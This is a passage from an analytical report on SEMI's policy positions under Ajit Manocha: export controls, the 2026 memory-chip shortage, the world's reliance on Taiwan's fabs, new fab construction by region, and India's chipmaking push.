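Equipment makers mainly risk losing sales in China, their largest market. Lam Research reported that 42% of its revenue came from China in its 2024 financial year and 34% in 2025. Chinese retaliation threatens a different group, the members that need gallium, germanium or rare earths. Rich Ashooh of Lam told a SEMICON West panel in 2025 that China had more leverage than during the first Trump administration.

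Different policies hurt different SEMI members. If the United States restricts exports alone, a Japanese toolmaker may win orders that an American one has to refuse. If Japan joins in, both lose those orders and the Chinese toolmakers in SEMI gain. Multilateral rules are fairer to SEMI's American members but more costly to some of the others. Almost all the foreign companies selling to China benefit when controls are narrow, which helps explain why SEMI nearly always asks for controls that are both multilateral and narrow.

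### Where SEMI wants government to stop

In 2026 a shortage of memory chips tested how much government involvement SEMI wants. AI data centres were buying so much high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers moved production away from the ordinary memory used in phones, laptops and cars. On 3 June a coalition of industries that buy the chips warned the Treasury and Commerce secretaries of an "urgent imbalance" (NCTA, *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage*, 2026) and asked for coordinated action (TIA, *Industry Coalition Letter on Memory Shortage*).

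SEMI replied on 1 July with a letter to four cabinet secretaries, *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026). Stockunas and Royal Kastens, SEMI's head of public policy, signed it, but Manocha did not. SEMI warned that "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions" could prolong the shortage, and argued that companies were already responding. It expected spending on equipment for memory fabs to rise 29% in 2026, to $52 billion.

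Constantin (2026), in *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*, summed up the letter's message as "leave the market alone", which fits its position on prices but not its other requests. Stockunas and Kastens asked for a longer and broader tax credit for chip factories, tax relief for buyers of electronics, easier environmental permits, trade agreements with allies to secure materials, and faster approval of medical devices that use newer, more plentiful types of memory.

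In the letter, SEMI accepts government money that makes a company more willing to build, but objects when officials tell the company what to make or charge. Both are really forms of intervention, because a tax credit for factories is also meant to change capacity decisions. SEMI's newsletter that month described its position as "incentives rather than intervention" (SEMI, 2026).

SEMI's position suits its members, which include Micron, SK hynix and Samsung. Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* that these are the three largest makers of the memory in shortest supply. High prices help them and hurt the industries that had written in June. SEMI may still be right that price limits would discourage new production, but a new fab takes years to build, and the letter offered buyers little relief in the meantime beyond tax breaks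 and long-term contracts.

In an August 2026 statement from SEMI, Manocha praised two senators for supporting the factory tax credit, which was due to expire at the end of the year, and called the credit a "pivotal tool" for attracting investment. His wish to have governments "in" the sector therefore includes funding for factories as well as diplomacy.

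## Reliance on Taiwan and the building of fabs elsewhere

The factory tax credit that Manocha praised in August 2026 is one of many subsidies for building fabs outside Taiwan. Governments pay them partly because an earthquake, a blockade or a war could stop production on the island. Manocha welcomes the new fabs, but he has said very little in public about that danger.

### How much of the world's chipmaking is in Taiwan

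TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, estimated that Taiwan had 46% of the world's foundry capacity in 2023, ahead of China with 26%, South Korea with 12% and the United States with 6%. *Semiconductor Supply Chain’s Blueprint Needs Redisgning* (Ghosh, 2024) reports that TrendForce expected subsidies elsewhere to reduce Taiwan's share to 41% by 2027. In a guest post for SEMI, the executive recruiters Jan-Bart Smits and David Harap put Taiwan's share of capacity at about 67%. They also give China 31%, which would leave 2% for everyone else, so the 67% is probably a share of foundry revenue. Taiwan's share of revenue is higher than its share of capacity because advanced chips sell for more per wafer.

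Taiwan's chip industry association said at SEMICON Taiwan that the island's companies took in $165.6 billion in 2024, according to SEMI (2025). That is about a quarter of world chip revenue. SIA, which counts revenue by seller, puts Taiwan's share at 6.5%. The association's figure is higher because it includes what foundries and packaging plants earn for making other companies' chips.

Taiwan's share of chipmaking capacity is highest for leading-edge chips. A 2021 report by SIA and Boston Consulting Group put it at 92% for the most advanced logic chips in 2019. TSMC, Taiwan's largest foundry, makes the AI processors that Nvidia, AMD and Google design. Taiwan's share has probably fallen since TSMC began producing advanced chips in Arizona, but in April 2025 the company expected the finished Arizona site to have only about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips.

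AI processors also need advanced packaging, which joins them to high-bandwidth memory. Jan Vardaman, the founder of TechSearch International, told a SEMICON West audience in 2025 that the United States had almost no capacity to make the advanced bases that these chips sit on. She said more American fabs would not solve the country's supply problem, because a wafer made in Arizona may still have to go to Asia for packaging.

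New fabs could not quickly replace Taiwan's. At SEMICON Europa in 2025, Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that builds fabs, said construction takes 20 months in Taiwan, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States. The owner then has to install the machines and raise the proportion of working chips. Smits and Harap put the cost of an advanced fab at $20 billion to $30 billion. They also note that engineers need about a decade of practice and that most already work in the existing clusters.

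### What Manocha has said about Taiwan

Manocha's reported remarks at SEMICON Taiwan are mostly praise. In September 2024 he said the industry was "counting on Taiwan to play a big role" in AI, according to Taipei Times. In the fuller statement in DQIndia (2024), he credited Taiwan with a supply chain that covers every stage from design to packaging, and expected it to stay "indispensable" into the 2040s.

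A year later he said that chips were "the foundation of humanity" and that the industry must keep advancing despite geopolitical challenges. DIGITIMES's *SEMI chief* reports that he also called Taiwan a central innovation hub. In September 2026 he forecast chip revenue of $2 trillion by 2030 and $3 trillion by 2035, according to Asia Electronics Industry's *SEMICON Taiwan 2026 Unveils AI Chip Growth Blueprint* (2026). None of these accounts mentions him discussing what would happen if Taiwan's fabs stopped.

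That subject is awkward to raise at an opening ceremony attended by Taiwan's premier. SEMI also has its own reasons to avoid it. SEMI runs the show, which had about 1,200 exhibitors in 2025, and the chief executive of ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, then chaired the executive committee of SEMI's international board. SEMI's Chinese members might also object if Manocha described Beijing as a threat.

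Manocha was more direct in a November 2024 interview in California for *Highlights 2025* (2025), a magazine from the German automation company Festo. He said the industry had learned from the pandemic, the climate and geopolitics that "we are very vulnerable" if only a few regions make chips. He did not name Taiwan, though his warning applies to it more than to anywhere else.

Manocha can call Taiwan indispensable and still want more hubs if he expects other regions to grow faster. If the industry tripled in size and a region's share fell from 46% to 30%, that region's output would still nearly double. A stoppage there would then leave customers short of almost twice as many chips as before, so a falling share doesn't mean that a stoppage would do less damage.

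Taiwanese companies are also building plants abroad. TSMC has projects in the United States, Japan and Germany, and GlobalWafers, which makes silicon wafers, ran 18 facilities in nine countries in 2024. President Lai Ching-te presents this as a way to spread risk among "trusted partners", according to TaiwanPlus' *Lai Pitches for Stronger Global Chip Supply Chain at Semicon Taiwan*. The overseas plants would survive a disaster in Taiwan, but they would have to run without their companies' head offices and research teams there.

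### Spare stock and spare factories

For decades manufacturers saved on storage by buying parts just in time, as they needed them. In September 2024 Manocha told Ghosh that the new principle was "just in case", which means keeping spare stock and second suppliers. He argued that slow demand had hidden the weaknesses behind the pandemic shortage, which the industry had never really fixed. He said SEMI was still redesigning the supply chain's "blueprint" on this principle.

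In August 2026, SEMI founded an alliance of materials companies in Taiwan. *SEMI半導體材料聯盟成立 串聯全球資源強化半導體材料供應鏈競爭力 聚焦供應韌性、國際合作、材料與產業鏈協同創新以及產業高值化* (蘇, 2026) reports that a Taiwanese official said the government would help the alliance find gaps in supply and consider alternative sources and safety stocks. SEMI also wants the alliance to bring more foreign materials companies to Taiwan, which would make Taiwan's fabs less likely to run short of materials but would put more of the industry on the island.

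Stockpiles last for weeks or months, and the chemicals in the 2019 dispute were hard to store. Protecting against a longer stoppage requires factories elsewhere, so Manocha called national chip programmes "a blessing" in Penang in 2023. He told Tech Wire Asia that he preferred the term "chip supremacy" to "nationalization", and that he was "all for growth in Southeast Asia". The word "supremacy" sits awkwardly with his view that no country can make chips alone. His argument works only if governments that want their own supply end up jointly paying for a network that other countries can also use.

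Keeping a second factory in reserve costs much more than keeping a full warehouse. Most of a fab's costs, such as its building and machines, stay the same however many wafers it makes. If it runs at 60% of capacity instead of 90%, it spreads those costs over a third fewer wafers, and the fixed cost of each wafer rises by half. Few companies would run a fab that way unless a customer or a government paid them to.

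By October 2026 Manocha was presenting new fabs mainly as a response to demand. In SEMI's forecast that month he said they would provide the "manufacturing foundation" for AI and other uses. AI customers will want the new fabs' full output, which is good for the owners but leaves little to replace lost supply if chip production in Taiwan stops. The 2026 memory shortage had already shown how little spare capacity the AI boom leaves.

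### Counting the new fabs

The table compares two counts of new chip factories. One is SEMI's December 2022 forecast of construction starts, as reported by DIGITIMES. The other is the list of sites due for completion that The Washington Times published with its Manocha interview in October 2023.

| Region | Construction starts, 2021–2023 | Completions, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 20 | 21 |
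| Taiwan | 14 | 16 |
| United States | 18 | 11, including Mexico |
| Europe and the Middle East | 17 | 10 |
| Japan | 6 | 8 |
| Southeast Asia | 6 | 3 |
| South Korea | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 84 | 72 |

The newspaper gave a total of 71, but its regional figures add up to 72. China and Taiwan have 37 of those 72 completions, or 51%, but only 40% of the construction starts. The two counts may define a new factory differently. Slow construction probably explains part of the gap, since many projects that began in the United States and Europe by 2023 could not open by 2026.

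Even the 2023 list would make the industry slightly less concentrated. If all 72 sites were the same size and together added 20% to the foundry capacity that TrendForce measured in 2023, Taiwan's share would fall from 46% to 42% and China's would rise from 26% to about 26.5%. Their combined share would drop from 72% to under 69%, because they would get only half of the new capacity. This calculation is rough, since fabs differ in size and some of the new ones make memory. But it suggests that the building boom reduces reliance on Taiwan slowly and does not reduce reliance on China.

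At SEMICON Europa in November 2025, Manocha said that 107 new fabs would come online by 2028. He called both the growth and the uncertainties "unprecedented" and asked for unprecedented solutions. SEMI's account of the speech does not describe those solutions.

SEMI's October 2026 forecast covers fabs that use 300mm wafers, the size used for nearly all advanced chips. Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026) reports that SEMI expects equipment spending in the Americas to rise from $18.1 billion in 2026 to $40.6 billion in 2029. *미국, 반도체 제조 강국 복귀 가속…12인치 장비 지출 2배 이상으로 늘린다* (이, 2026) reports that Clark Tseng of SEMI gave the same figures for US spending. The US and Americas totals should differ little because almost all of the region's 300mm fabs are in the United States.

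World spending on machines is due to rise from $149 billion to $227 billion over the same period, so the Americas' share would grow from 12% to 18%. The United States has seven of the 38 fabs or production lines due to start construction in 2026 and 2027. That is 18% of the total, slightly below its 21% share in the 2022 count, which was not limited to 300mm fabs. American spending is growing quickly, but there is no clear sign that the country is getting a larger share of new projects.

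### Fabs that share suppliers

New fabs add less resilience when they depend on the same suppliers as the old ones. Suppose two fabs in different countries can replace each other, and each has a 5% chance of being down in a given month. Both are down only 0.25% of the time. If both also need a chemical from a single supplier, which has a 2% chance of failing, the chance of losing all production rises to about 2.2%. Adding a third fab lowers that chance only to 2.0%, but adding a second chemical supplier instead lowers it to 0.3%.

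At the Munich event where Manocha spoke, Fabio Gualandris of the chipmaker STMicroelectronics said that European fabs get all their raw materials from outside the region. TSMC and three European partners are building a €10 billion fab in Dresden, and its managers are trying to attract local suppliers. Some shared dependencies will remain wherever the fabs are, including chip-design software and ASML's lithography machines. In chip-design software, three companies hold about 74% of the market, according to Smits and Harap.

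Japan is in a better position because it already makes many of the chemicals and machines used in chipmaking. Manocha said in 2023 that Japan "has all the ingredients you need" and could easily step up. He was discussing Rapidus, a new company that wants to make leading-edge chips there. The Washington Times questioned whether Rapidus could raise enough money, and the Japanese government has since become its main backer.

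### India's one fab

India had almost no chip manufacturing in 2023, when Manocha told The Washington Times that it lacked an "eco-system" to support fabs, though new policies might create one. He expected Micron's new plant there to be a "catalyst".

In September 2024 he told Ghosh that more than 80 fabs were under construction worldwide, just one of them in India. He said the industry would need another 50 to 60 to reach $1 trillion in revenue, and that India should go after "maybe 10, 15 or 20" of them. In 2026 he said India had about one of the roughly 150 fabs planned by 2030.

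Manocha thought India lacked technology partners for advanced chips and a coordinated way to train workers, for which he proposed an academy. He said that India's subsidies covered 70% to 75% of a project's cost and that capital would not be an issue. India has about 20% of the world's chip designers, according to Ghosh, but designing chips is poor preparation for running a fab. Ghosh estimated that India would need 10,000 to 13,000 skilled engineers by 2027.

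The skills gap was still there two years later. In August 2026, executives at NI, which sells test equipment, said India was short of engineers with experience in production testing (Thomas, 2026, *India chip manufacturing push exposes production-test skills gap, NI says*). NI benefits when customers worry about testing, but the shortage matters because most of the projects India has approved are for packaging and testing.

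Packaging and test plants are easier to build than fabs. Micron's $2.75 billion plant in Gujarat packages and tests memory made elsewhere. CG Semi, a joint venture with Japanese and Thai partners, opened a pilot packaging line in the same state in August 2025. India's main fab project is Tata Electronics' plant at Dholera, Gujarat, which uses technology from PSMC, a Taiwanese foundry. In August 2026 Thomas said India's new packaging plants and fabs were still moving toward manufacturing.

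A country with one fab struggles to attract suppliers because a gas or chemical company needs several customers nearby to justify a plant. Chipmakers, in turn, prefer places where such suppliers already operate. This is the best argument for Manocha's large target, since 10 fabs could support a local supply industry. Even the United States has trouble attracting suppliers. At a SEMI forum before SEMICON West in October 2026, an Intel vice president urged Taiwanese suppliers to set up spare parts and service abroad early, according to 林 (2026), in *台美攜手強化半導體韌性！首屆台灣供應鏈論壇驚艷 SEMICON West Intel、美光力挺生態系合作*.

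India is looking to Japan for some of the missing suppliers. Manocha took part in an India–Japan forum at SEMICON Japan in December 2025, along with the toolmaker Tokyo Electron and the photoresist maker Tokyo Ohka Kogyo. Electronics Media's *India–Japan Semiconductor Forum Strengthens Trusted Global Partnership* reports a commitment to "convert trust into execution" but no investments, and it does not quote Manocha.

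The Dholera fab will do little to reduce reliance on Taiwan for AI chips. Tata's agreement with PSMC covers processes from 28 to 110 nanometres, which are used to make mature chips. The fab's output would compete mainly with China's, so India could become a second source of chips for cars and appliances.

### The cost of duplicate capacity

Smits and Harap write that full self-sufficiency would raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. In the $630 billion market they describe, even a 35% increase would cost buyers about $220 billion a year. That is more than the car industry lost in the 2021 shortage, which Smits and Harap put at $210 billion. Manocha does not propose full self-sufficiency. Regional diversification should cost less, because each region can still import what it makes badly, but chips from a new American or European fab will probably be more expensive than Taiwanese ones.

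Subsidies spare the companies that decide what to build part of this cost. If the Indian government and a state together pay 75% of a $10 billion fab, the owner risks only $2.5 billion and may go ahead even if it expects weak sales. If many governments do the same, they can create a glut of chips. The risk is greatest for mature chips, which China's 20 fabs in the 2022 count were meant to make and India's new fab will also make. A price collapse could then close unsubsidised fabs, including some in the places that diversification was supposed to strengthen.

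Manocha was not worried about this in 2023. He predicted steeper upturns and "very few shallow down cycles", and he has so far been right about total sales because of the AI boom. But AI customers mostly buy leading-edge processors and advanced memory, so their orders won't fill a fab that makes 90-nanometre chips.

SEMI's equipment members earn money from equipping a new fab even if it later runs half empty. Their worldwide billings reached $48.84 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a third consecutive record, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). In July a press release from Bengaluru, *Global Chip Equipment Spending Surges, Creating New Opportunities for India's Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2026), promoted the boom as an opening for India and quoted Manocha on the growth in spending. Larger stocks and second suppliers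 for scarce materials would cost less than new fabs and protect chipmakers from many short disruptions, but they would bring toolmakers far fewer orders.
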